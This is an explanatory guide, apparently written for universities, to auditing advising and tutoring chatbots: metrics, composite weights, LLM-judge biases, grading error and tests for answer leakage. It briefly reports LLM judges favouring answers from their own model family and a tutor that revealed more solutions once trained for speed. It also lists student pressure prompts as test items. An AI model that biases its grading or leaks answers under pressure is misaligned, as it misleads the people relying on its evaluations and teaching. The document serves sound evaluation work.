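Relevancy is nearly useless for telling a true answer from a false one. "Yes, you need a visa" and "No, you don't need a visa" both lead to the question "Do I need a visa?", so they get almost the same score.

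An answer that omits the decisive condition is the most dangerous of the five in advising, because it can score highly on three of the four metrics. An automated audit is unlikely to catch the omission without a reference that lists the condition.

Relevancy metrics can also penalize a chatbot for correctly declining to answer. According to AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which reproduces the Ragas metric, the software sets the score to 0 if it flags all the generated results as non-committal. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* explains that relevance depends only on the question and the answer, so the metric can't account for whether the documents contained the information. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have no answer in the documents. A chatbot that declines those 20 and scores 0.9 on the rest averages 0.72, while one that makes up 20 plausible answers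 can average 0.9.

A justified refusal with a link to the international office is useful but scores 0 on relevancy, so relevancy is not the "upper bound on potential usefulness" that Daitx and Amar call it. Faithfulness can't score such a refusal either, since an answer without claims gives zero divided by zero. Auditors should leave questions that warrant a refusal out of the relevancy average and report the rate of correct refusals separately, as the Marburg researchers did.

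### What a composite score hides

ApplyBoard's study combines lack of faithfulness (1 minus faithfulness), lack of relevancy (1 minus relevancy) and ANAH v2 into a composite score, where lower is better. The formula is unpublished, but it can't be a plain average, which would give GPT-OSS 20b (0.49 + 0.25 + 0.29) ÷ 3 = 0.34 instead of the published 0.37. Weights of about 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30 reproduce all fourteen published values, allowing for rounding, so faithfulness probably has the most weight.

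Another organisation could reasonably trust the sentence-by-sentence method more and choose weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shares the best published composite, would then score:

(0.2 × 0.16) + (0.2 × 0.34) + (0.6 × 0.23) = 0.032 + 0.068 + 0.138 = 0.238

For Gemini 2.5 Pro the same calculation gives 0.052 + 0.062 + 0.078 = 0.192. This table shows the seven best configurations under the new weights, along with GPT-OSS 20b:

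| Configuration | Lack of faithfulness | Lack of relevancy | ANAH v2 | Published | Plain average | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.233 | 0.192 |
| GPT-5-mini thinking | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.273 | 0.216 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.267 | 0.224 |
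| Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.226 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.267 | 0.236 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.243 | 0.238 |
| GPT-OSS 20b | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.343 | 0.322 |

Flash falls from first to seventh. Rounding in the published scores could lift it to sixth but no higher. If lack of faithfulness gets the 0.6 weight instead, Flash is first again, with 0.210 to Pro's 0.244. The models' answers are the same in each ranking, so a supplier that can choose the weights after seeing the scores has a good chance of finding a set that favours its product.

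Equal weighting also favors some metrics over others. Faithfulness varies by 0.33 across the fourteen configurations and relevancy by only 0.11, so faithfulness has about three times as much influence on the average. Two of the three components measure whether the answer is supported, and none measures whether it is complete.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini thinking, o3-mini and both Claude thinking configurations on all three metrics, so no set of weights can put any of those five ahead of it. An auditor should first drop any model that another candidate matches or beats on every metric. The university then has to choose among the remaining models by deciding which kind of error it minds more, and a composite score only hides that decision.

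### Weighting errors by their consequences

ANAH v2 measures how often hallucinations occur, although Daitx and Amar call it a "hallucination severity index". It counts advice to buy unnecessary travel insurance the same as a false promise of visa-free entry.

Suppose chatbots A and B each give 100 answers. A makes 10 minor mistakes, and B makes 2 minor mistakes and 3 serious ones. B is more accurate, with 95% to A's 90%. But if a minor mistake counts as 1 point and a serious one as w points, A loses 10 points and B loses 2 + 3w, so B is worse if w is more than about 2.7. To rank A above B, advisers only need to agree that a refused visa is at least three times as bad as a wasted trip to the office, not whether it is 20 or 100 times as bad.

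Weights work less well within a single answer. In the study-permit example, the auditor might give 5 points each to the passport, the letter, the form and the proof of funds, 2 to the fingerprints and 1 to applying online. The answer then earns 16 of 23 points, and its recall rises from 0.67 to 0.70, because the other important items it got right outweigh the error that will get the application refused. It is safer to mark an answer wrong whenever it omits a condition that the key lists as decisive, whatever else it contains.

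Scoring should also make a wrong answer cost more than no answer. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved documents, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. The size of the penalty determines when guessing pays. If a chatbot's answer has a probability p of being right and a mistake costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if:

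p > L ÷ (1 + L)

CRAG deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. That is far too lenient for visa advice. If the university wants its chatbot to refer students to staff unless it has at least a 90% chance of being right, the penalty should be 9 points.

CRAG's zero for missing answers also needs adjusting, because it covers "I don't know", system errors and requests to clarify the question alike. An advising chatbot should get credit for asking a student's nationality before answering a visa question, and for declining to answer when the documents contain no answer, but not for an empty reply.

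### Who should choose the metrics

Software engineers can calculate any of these scores, but they may not know which mistakes ruin an application. For *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) worked for a year with learning engineers, the data specialists who build educational software, to design metrics for a digital textbook. Students summarise each page, and a chatbot helps those whose summaries fall short to revise them.

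The researchers started with 27 possible measures, mostly from a survey of AI trustworthiness. In group sessions, the engineers dropped measures of privacy, safety and robustness. They reasoned that their readers were adults, and that a better prompt can't fix a model that leaks data. A primary school would probably choose differently. The engineers added measures of readability and of whether feedback is specific enough to act on, and they judged claims against the textbook passage. The final set has 20 measures in five groups: truthfulness, diplomacy (not agreeing with a student's mistakes), disposition, learning methods and response quality.

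Twelve learning engineers then compared chatbot replies in pairs. The replies came from five prompts and responded to 30 real student conversations. The engineers also saw the metrics for half of the pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 without the metrics and 0.49 with them. Both are below 0.67, the usual minimum for reliable judgements.

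The prompt with the most violations did best overall, winning 65% of its match-ups. When the metrics were hidden, the engineers chose it 50 times and the prompt with the fewest violations 38 times, but when the metrics were visible they chose each 43 times. Several engineers felt torn between the metrics and their own scoring guide, whose first rule was that the chatbot must not give students phrases to copy. One mostly ignored the metrics because they seemed unconnected to that guide.

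Coscia and colleagues conclude that visible metrics made the experts' decisions more reliable, but the evidence is only suggestive. People may agree more simply because they are looking at the same chart, and four of the twelve had helped design the metrics or the charts. The engineers tended to choose replies with fewer violations when they could see the violations, but the 95% intervals for the two conditions overlap slightly, so the shift isn't significant by the researchers' own rule. The study also didn't measure whether students wrote better summaries, so it can't show whether the engineers were wrong to like the winning prompt or the metrics counted the wrong things.

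The interviews may be more useful to a university than the scores. Some engineers ignored measures they didn't understand, and one stopped trusting several after disagreeing with how the software had calculated them. Others used the metrics as a checklist and noticed problems they had missed. The researchers recommend linking each metric to the scoring guide, letting experts adjust the weights, and reminding them of any violations they ignore.

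For an advising chatbot, advisers and technical staff should choose the metrics together. They can look for a metric that detects each of the serious mistakes the advisers named for the question set. A few students should also check the list, since no students helped design the textbook metrics and they may care about things that staff overlook. The group can test its choices in an afternoon by taking ten good answers, deleting the mention of proof of funds or changing a deadline, and scoring both versions. If a metric's score barely changes, the university shouldn't rely on it to catch that error. The group should agree on the metrics' weights before anyone sees the candidates' scores.

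## Who grades the answers, and how grading errors change a comparison

Once the group has chosen its metrics, someone has to grade the answers. Running 200 questions three times on each of four models produces 2,400 answers. Advisers can mark these by hand, a computer can check them against fixed rules, or the university can pay for a language-model judge. All three methods make mistakes, and the mistakes distort the comparison most when they affect one model more than another.

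### Rules, people and models

A fixed rule, such as a search for the phrase "proof of funds", takes almost no computing time and always gives the same answer the same mark. But it can fail right answers that use other words, as Hua and colleagues showed, and a search for "proof of funds" would also pass the wrong answer "you won't need proof of funds". Rules work better for dates, fees and multiple-choice letters than for explanations. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tried a simple rule for spotting incorrect answers on 300 chatbot replies. It flagged 132 of the 208 replies that a reference model had passed.

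People can recognise a right answer however the chatbot words it, but they are slow and they disagree with each other. At three minutes each, 2,400 answers take 120 hours to mark, or 240 if two advisers mark every one. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had three graduate-level language researchers pick the better of two chatbot answers 400 times. One grader left no notes and agreed with the others only slightly more often than chance, so the team dropped that grader under criteria it had set in advance. The remaining two gave the same verdict on 66.5% of the pairs. Advisers working from a dated answer key should agree more often, since the key leaves less to personal preference.

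Grading the 2,400 answers with a language model would cost roughly $1 to $17. This estimate uses the prices that Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* to compare pairs of answers with five models from 2026. When the researchers resubmitted pairs of answers that had been written for everyday requests, these models gave the same verdict 91% to 98% of the time. Typed decision models, which return only a probability for each allowed verdict, cost 37 times less and were mostly more consistent, but irrelevant details influenced them more.

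LLM judges are least accurate on answers that people also find hard to grade. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), they were about 96% accurate overall but only 62% to 66% on ambiguous items, depending on the prompt. It makes sense to check fees and dates with rules, use an LLM judge for most other answers, and have advisers grade unclear answers and check the judge.

### What sways a judge

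A judge that sees two answers side by side may favour whichever comes first. In Awuni and colleagues' study, four families of older open models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers were swapped, more than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Swapping affects newer models much less. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, it changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond normal variation for five judges from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 for two older judges. An auditor can ask in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, or avoid the problem by having the judge mark each answer separately against the key.

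Repeating the test doesn't reveal this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for agreeing with itself, where 1 is perfect, yet it picked the answer in one position 69% of the time.

Studies differ on how an answer's length affects its grade. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models ranked answers to doctors' questions, and an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. The five newer judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues penalised padding when it was added to the better answer. The results probably differ because a naturally longer medical answer may cover more, while padding adds only words. Preferences also varied between judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026), where a Llama model favoured padded answers, a Claude model favoured shorter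 ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. An auditor can test a judge by padding twenty correct answers and seeing whether the marks change.

Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone also changed the verdicts of both old and new judges. The rewrites may have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect.

A judge's preference for its own model family is the bias that most threatens a comparison of models. To separate this bias from answer quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also ranked it first, so most of that high ranking was probably deserved. Still, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an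 average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were right.

Awuni and colleagues found that answers got 3 to 8 percentage points more support from judges in the same model family as the answer's writer than from other judges, even though no model judged its own answers. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, because the effect shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with a panel of three judges, found no strong sign of the effect except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. Still, a university should choose a judge from a family that none of the candidates uses, which means asking suppliers which models their products run on.

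### Blinding, double grading and kappa

Blinding means hiding from graders which product wrote each answer. Someone outside the grading team removes product names and formatting, gives each answer a code and shuffles the answers. Graders also shouldn't know which product the university hopes to buy or what marks other graders gave. Blinding mainly protects against human prejudice and does little for model judges. Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference was slightly stronger with the names hidden (1.24 places) than with them visible (1.15).

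In double grading, two people mark the same answers independently. Suppose two advisers mark 200 answers as sound or unsound. Each flags 20 as unsound, but they flag only 8 of the same ones. They agree on 176 answers, or 88%, which sounds good. But two people who each flagged a random tenth would agree on 82%:

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieve:

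kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. This low value is a reason for caution, because of the 32 answers that at least one adviser flagged, both flagged only 8.

Norman and colleagues rightly recommend reporting kappa beside any agreement figure, but their own example is misleading. On one test, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the difference to chance, but with three equally common verdicts, correcting 85% agreement for chance gives a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out ties and the kappa apparently includes them, which would explain much of the gap. Auditors should calculate both figures from the same answers.

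In adjudication, the two advisers reread the disputed answer with the official page open, and a third person decides if they still disagree. The team should calculate kappa before this step and keep the original marks. If the advisers disagreed because the answer key was vague, the team has to rewrite the key and regrade every product's answer to that question. Otherwise, the product that prompted the change will be graded by a different standard from the rest.

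Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence that a grade is correct than agreement between two people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. It also cites research in which model graders marked essays lower than people did and penalised minor errors that people overlooked. A second model judge may repeat the first one's mistakes, so people must do at least some of the checking.

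### How an accurate judge can invent a difference

When grades are used for a comparison, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than their total number, but accuracy reflects only the total. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, switching from the basic prompt to the longest one left accuracy at about 96%, but the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81% to 52%.

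Suppose a share p of a model's answers contain unsupported claims. The judge misses a share β (beta) of these and wrongly flags a share α (alpha) of the sound answers. The rate it reports is therefore:

measured rate = (1 − β) × p + α × (1 − p)

Subtracting the true rate p leaves the signed bias, which is positive if the judge flags too many answers and negative if it flags too few:

bias = α × (1 − p) − β × p

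Each model's measured rate is its true rate plus its bias. Subtracting one model's measured rate from the other's gives:

measured gap − true gap = bias for model B − bias for model A

Crayton derives this identity for two prompts, and epidemiologists have long used the same algebra for medical tests that work better on some groups than on others. Grading errors cancel out of the comparison only if the two biases are equal.

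In this invented example, both models make unsupported claims in 10% of their answers. The judge catches all of them but wrongly flags 2% of A's sound answers and 12% of B's:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With unsupported claims, all flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged | 18 of 900 | 108 of 900 |
| Measured rate | 11.8% | 20.8% |

The judge grades 93.7% of the answers correctly, yet its grades show a 9-point gap between two equally good models. The significance tests described earlier do not detect this error. With 300 questions, the unpaired 95% interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 15 points, so the university would conclude that B is worse. Asking more questions would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

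A judge could plausibly treat two models this differently. If B adds true details that the references lack, or writes in a style the judge penalizes, the judge will mark more of its sound answers as unsupported.

Equal error rates do less harm, but they still distort the result. If α and β are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − α − β). A judge that misses 20% of unsound answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would turn a true gap of 20 points into 15. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, equal rates can shrink a gap but can't create or reverse one. A single model's score, however, can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. That judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates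 it if the true figure is above 75%.

### Crayton's evidence

Crayton asked six models about 180 invented cities, films and scientists, using six prompts that put different amounts of pressure on the model. Scoring software used fixed rules to flag any reply that made a specific claim about the invented thing, and sent ambiguous replies to a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another model, Mistral Large 3, supplied the reference verdicts.

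In a balanced sample of 288 replies, 48 for each of six prompts, the software had a pooled F1 (precision and recall combined) of 0.916. That high score may not make comparisons between prompts reliable, because the software wrongly flagged 2.6% of sound replies under one prompt (1 of 38) and 33.3% under another (7 of 21). These counts are small, and a test across all six prompts could not rule out equal rates (p = 0.11).

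The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under different prompts. One prompt neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and another expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. According to the software, the confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. According to the reference verdicts, it raised the rate by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 7.8. Two other comparisons changed less when the reference verdicts replaced the software's. One difference fell from 11.3 points to 7.0, and the other rose from 16.3 to 16.7.

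The reference raters were language models, so the study measures the software's disagreement with another model rather than with the truth. A second rater, MiniMax M3, also put the first gap at 2.3 points, but both raters could be making the same mistakes. Crayton compared prompts rather than models. Applying the result to a choice between two models is an inference from the algebra, which works for any two things being compared, and Crayton's figures can't show how large the distortion would be.

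Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this more directly by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions with a known answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the key, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. On a separate set of questions, the judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made nearly the same mistake against a model from its own family, so a judge's family doesn't reliably predict which model it will favour.

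The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right option. Some of their apparent errors may therefore have been correct answers with poor reasoning. The judges would then be more reliable than they appear, but their scores would still be useless for comparing accuracy.

It is tempting to correct the scores with a formula:

corrected rate = (measured rate − α) ÷ (1 − α − β)

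For model B in the invented example, this gives (0.208 − 0.12) ÷ 0.88 = 0.10, the correct value. But the auditor has to know α and β for each model separately. When Fiedler used Qwen's error rates to correct both models' scores under Mistral Large, Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33. Estimating separate rates requires many hand-marked answers. Crayton had 48 replies per prompt for this, and correction reduced the 7-point gap to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

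### A check for a small team

Crayton turns these lessons into a seven-step protocol. A university with two advisers, two finalist products and 300 questions could adapt it as follows.

1. **Write down the comparison.** Before seeing any scores, the team defines an unsound answer, names the two products and decides how large a distortion it will accept, such as 3 points.
2. **Draw 100 questions at random and take both products' answers to each.** The sample shouldn't consist of the answers that look most doubtful. Crayton's software had an F1 of 0.669 on a sample rich in difficult replies and 0.916 on the balanced one. A hard sample is useful for finding faults, but it doesn't estimate the usual error rate.
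3. **Have both advisers grade the 200 answers blind.** At three minutes each, this takes each adviser ten hours. They calculate kappa and then settle their disagreements.
4. **Count the judge's errors separately for each product.** If the team also uses fixed rules, it should count their errors separately from the judge's.
5. **Compare the two gaps.** The team calculates the difference between the products once from the judge's marks and once from the advisers', using the same 100 questions.
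6. **Decide what to report.** If the gaps agree within the limit, the team can use the judge's marks for all 300 questions. If only the direction agrees, it should claim only the direction. If the direction changes, it shouldn't use the judge's ranking.
7. **Repeat the check after any change** to the judge, its instructions, the products or the kind of questions.

Suppose the check produces these counts:

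| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound answers, according to the advisers | 12 | 9 |
| Sound answers the judge flagged | 2 | 7 |
| Unsound answers the judge missed | 4 | 1 |
| Unsound answers, according to the judge | 10 | 15 |
| Signed bias | −2 points | +6 points |

The judge's grades match the advisers' on 93% of the answers. B is worse by 5 points on the judge's grades, but A is worse by 3 on the advisers'. The judge's errors shifted the gap by 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 15, assuming it misgraded no more than one answer per question. The team should drop the judge's ranking, but it can't declare B the winner, because a 3-point gap on 100 questions could easily be due to chance. The advisers could grade the other 400 answers, which would take another 20 hours each. Or the team could try another judge and check it on fresh questions, but it shouldn't keep switching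 judges until one ranks its preferred product higher.

A check this small can miss moderate differences. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates takes about 292 sound answers on each side when the rates are around 20% to 30%. If a full check is impractical, the advisers could at least read every answer that decides the ranking, which means those where the judge passed one product and failed the other.

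### When there is no single right answer

When an advising question has several good answers, a grader's agreement with the chatbot is hard to interpret. Lekan and Pardos (2025), in *AI-Augmented Advising*, surveyed 33 students at the University of California, Berkeley, who had not yet chosen a major. GPT-4 received each student's interests, favourite courses and career ideas, and a list of 111 majors. It recommended one major, explained why and answered the student's questions. Then 25 of the university's advisers recommended majors for the same students and rated GPT-4's work.

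On average, the advisers rated GPT-4's explained recommendations 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and its answers to the students' questions 3.8. But they chose the same major as GPT-4 only 33% of the time. An audit that reported only the ratings or only the agreement would make GPT-4 look either ready for use or like a failure, depending on which it reported.

Some disagreements were small, such as applied mathematics instead of mathematics. Others were large, such as when GPT-4 suggested astrophysics for a student whose adviser chose English. The study can't show whether 33% agreement is low, because each case had only one human verdict, as in Corsi and colleagues' marking study. Two advisers might also agree only a third of the time.

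The high ratings are also ambiguous, because advisers may have thought that several majors would suit the student, or a fluent explanation may have impressed them. In sixteen responses, advisers praised GPT-4's use of the student's details, and one wrote that bioengineering, which GPT-4 had suggested, had "totally slipped my mind". In nine, they called its advice reductive or lacking in nuance, and in nine they wanted it to ask questions or discuss options instead of announcing an answer.

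Advisers who saw GPT-4's choice first agreed with it 38% of the time, compared with 29% for those who chose first. With so few students, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). An auditor should still have advisers write down their own recommendation before they see the chatbot's, since this is easy to do and prevents the chatbot's choice from influencing theirs.

For questions like these, at least two advisers should answer independently, so that the auditor can compare how much the chatbot agrees with the advisers to how much the advisers agree with each other. The advisers should then mark whether the chatbot's advice is acceptable for that student, even if they would have advised something else. The auditor can still check some parts of the answer against the university's rules, such as whether a major is full or whether the student lacks its prerequisites.

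The auditor should also look at all the recommendations together. In Lekan and Pardos's tables, GPT-4 recommended computer science to 10 of the 33 students. The advisers chose it for 3, and a joint programme that includes it for another 3. Two of the advisers' comments raised the problem of steering students towards popular majors, but someone rating one student's answer at a time is unlikely to see how often this happens.

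## Testing whether a model teaches instead of answering

A homework problem usually has one right answer, unlike a question about which major to choose, but a tutor shouldn't simply give it to the student. Suppose a student trying to solve 3(x + 2) = 18 writes 3x + 2 = 18, gets x = 16/3 and asks the chatbot for help. A full solution ending in x = 4 would score well in an advising audit, but she could copy it without learning what she did wrong.

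A tutoring audit has to test how the model responds when a student makes a mistake, for example when she expands 3(x + 2) = 18 as 3x + 2 = 18. The tutor should diagnose the error, which is that she multiplied the x by 3 but not the 2. It should give a hint before a solution, perhaps by asking what the 3 in front of the brackets applies to. England's government expects AI products for schools to work in that order. The hint should not leak the answer, as "Remember that 3 × 2 is 6" would by doing the missing step for her. The tutor should also adapt over several turns, because another hint about brackets won't help if she corrects the line to 3x + 6 = 18 but then adds 6 to the 18 instead of subtracting it.

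Counting how many problems students finish doesn't measure whether a model teaches, and may reward it for giving answers instead. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 tutoring studies, cites an experiment with simulated students in which training a tutor to get problems solved quickly made it reveal more solutions.

### A tutor that may ask but not tell

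In *ExplainRoute*, Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026) audited a programming tutor that is allowed to ask about code but not to explain it. They used SelfCode, a public collection of 1,770 learners' explanations of single lines of Java. Each comes with an expert's explanation and a rating from 1 to 5 of how close the two are in meaning. The collection covers only 57 lines of code, so when they split the data, they kept all the explanations of a line together. That left 443 explanations of 11 lines for the final test.

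One model wrote all the replies, under five conditions:

- **Direct:** the tutor explains the line.
- **Open:** the tutor asks the learner to explain the line, or the effect of a small change to it, in their own words.
- **Socratic:** the tutor asks one question about the idea that seems to be missing.
- **Adaptive:** another model first classifies the learner's explanation as incorrect, partial, adequate or uncertain, and the tutor then chooses between an open and a Socratic question.
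- **No-State:** the tutor asks an open question without seeing the learner's explanation.

Every reply has the same labelled fields, including a diagnosis, a question, an answer and a leakage-risk label. Software rejects a Direct reply if its answer field is empty, and any other reply if that field is filled. Rejected replies are not repaired and stay in the results. All replies in the four question-asking conditions passed, while six Direct replies failed because they lacked an answer.

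The researchers also hid the expert explanations and ratings from the software that generated the replies. After generating all 2,215 replies, the software recorded a hash of each output file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The analysis program opened the ratings only after this step. This procedure prevents anyone from adjusting the tutor to fit the expert explanations and ratings, and a university could copy it at almost no cost.

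A judge model, MiniMax-M2.7, rated the replies to 93 of the 443 explanations on five qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The composite is the average of the five ratings, and the table shows three of them.

| Condition | Diagnosis | Actionability | Leakage safety | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.161 | 2.828 | 4.828 | 4.204 |
| Open | 4.452 | 4.505 | 4.978 | 4.598 |
| Socratic | 4.484 | 4.624 | 4.935 | 4.658 |
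| Adaptive | 4.398 | 4.462 | 4.957 | 4.516 |
| No-State | 1.989 | 2.634 | 4.688 | 2.819 |

No-State is an ablation, a test that removes one component, here the learner's explanation, to measure what it contributes. The fairest comparison is with Open, because both conditions use the same model and the same kind of question, and neither has a diagnosing step. Seeing the learner's explanation raised the composite by 1.778 points (95% interval 1.51 to 2.11), so the tutor was responding to the learner and not just asking a stock question about the line. This needed checking because Adak and colleagues cite research in which models barely changed their teaching in response to students' errors. Some of the gap is built into the scoring, since a tutor that can't see an explanation can't diagnose it. But hiding the explanation also lowered actionability (whether the learner can do something with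 the reply), by slightly more than it lowered the composite.

Adapting the strategy to the learner brought no benefit. Adaptive's composite score was 0.082 points below Open's and 0.142 below Socratic's. The paper gives two sets of intervals for these gaps, and the interval for the gap with Socratic excludes zero in only one of them. Neither set is very reliable, because there were only 11 lines of code. Adaptive also took about 6 seconds per reply, while both fixed strategies took less than 4, so on this evidence a university should use a fixed strategy.

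The diagnosing model's errors may explain the result. Gai and colleagues counted expert ratings of 1 or 2 as incorrect, 3 as partial and 4 or 5 as adequate. The model identified 26 of the 265 explanations that were incorrect by that standard. It classified 23% of all the explanations correctly, whereas labelling every explanation incorrect would have been right 60% of the time. The tutor's choice of question matched the researchers' reference rule 60.5% of the time, compared with 59.8% for always asking a Socratic question.

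Some of the model's apparent mistakes may come from the labels, though. One learner described the line `int maxValue=values[0];` as "Initialize a max value by taking the first value", which most programming teachers would probably accept. The study labeled it "incorrect" because it had a low rating for similarity to the expert's explanation, and so counted the model's verdict of "adequate" as a mistake. But a short explanation can be right without resembling the expert's. Anyone who reuses this design should have a teacher label the learners' actual misconceptions.

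Three teaching assistants from an introductory Java course then rated 40 of the cases under all five conditions (200 replies). Their composite scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's. They also rated Adaptive above No-State, but by 0.74 points compared with the judge's 1.70, and they rated Adaptive about the same as both fixed strategies. The correlation is only moderate, and some of it probably comes from the assistants and the judge all giving No-State lower scores, so it is weak evidence that the judge can tell a good question from a slightly better one. The assistants' agreement on the composite was low (a kappa of 0.32), partly because they gave most replies nearly full marks. They and the judge also saw the name of each condition, which may have influenced their ratings.

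Gai and colleagues rightly do not claim that the tutor improves learning. No student ever answered its questions, and Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that trials with real students have produced conflicting findings.

### Leaks that format rules miss

The tutor can leave the answer field empty and still reveal the answer through the wording of its question, as Gai and colleagues acknowledge. It asked the learner who wrote about the "first value" why the code initialises with the first element. This gave nothing away because the learner had already mentioned it, but the same question would reveal the answer to a learner who had no idea what `values[0]` means. Checking that the field is empty can't detect this, because whether a question reveals the answer depends on what the learner has already worked out.

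The study's other checks on leakage are not much better. The tutor labels the risk of its own replies, and it labelled all 443 Adaptive replies low-risk. The judge gave the Direct replies 4.828 out of 5 for leakage safety, even though they explain the code outright. It gave a lower score to No-State, which wasn't allowed to give answers. Perhaps the judge rated an answer as safe wherever the condition called for one. Either way, the score is no use for auditing leaks, because it doesn't distinguish giving the answer from withholding it.

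It would be better for a teacher to list the steps that the student still has to find. For the equation, these are multiplying the 2 by 3, subtracting 6 from both sides and dividing by 3. The grader then marks whether the reply states any step that the student hasn't stated. The auditor should also add some of these steps to good hints and check that the grader catches them.

Adak and colleagues distinguish between answers a model reveals through ordinary helpfulness and answers it reveals because a student presses for them. The test set therefore needs some messages that apply pressure, such as "my deadline is in ten minutes" or "my teacher said you could tell me". It should also include a student who keeps guessing and asks whether each guess is right, because a tutor that always replies yes or no will eventually confirm the answer.

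A tutor that revealed nothing would pass all these tests but be useless to a student who is stuck. *TutorMoments-Preview*, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests whether a model can judge when to help. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and picked out 520 moments when the tutor had to choose how to respond. In half of them the student needed scaffolding, meaning support that makes a problem more accessible, and in the other half the tutor should have pushed the student to think harder.

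*TutorMoments Preview*, the accompanying paper, found that models with a minimal prompt often gave students too much support and rarely pushed them. The public leaderboard ranks models by their results with a longer prompt that explains the trade-off between support and pushing. A university whose own prompt doesn't mention this trade-off should probably expect worse results than the leaderboard shows.

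The human tutors in the transcripts, scored by the same method, responded appropriately in 46% of the scaffolding cases and 18% of the others. These figures don't describe human tutoring in general, because the teachers deliberately chose moments when the tutoring could have gone better. A supplier could easily misuse them to claim that its product beats human tutors.

### What published benchmarks offer a buyer

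Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ELBench*, tested nine models, two of them specialised for education. The benchmark has four modules: General Capability (894 items), Safety and Trustworthiness (1,000), Basic Education (45) and High-Level Cultivation (1,000). Basic Education covers explaining a topic, writing questions, planning lessons and guiding a simulated student through a problem over several turns. High-Level Cultivation tests educational judgement, such as which reply would best support a struggling student. The overall score is the plain average of the four modules. These are six of the nine models:

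| Model | Overall | Safety | Basic Education | Cultivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.7 | 89.7 | 84.9 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.4 | 70.2 | 94.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.1 | 78.5 | 92.7 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 76.6 | 94.4 | 75.1 |
| Safe-InnoSpark (education) | 77.0 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 65.2 |
| InnoSpark-235B (education) | 76.4 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 65.9 |

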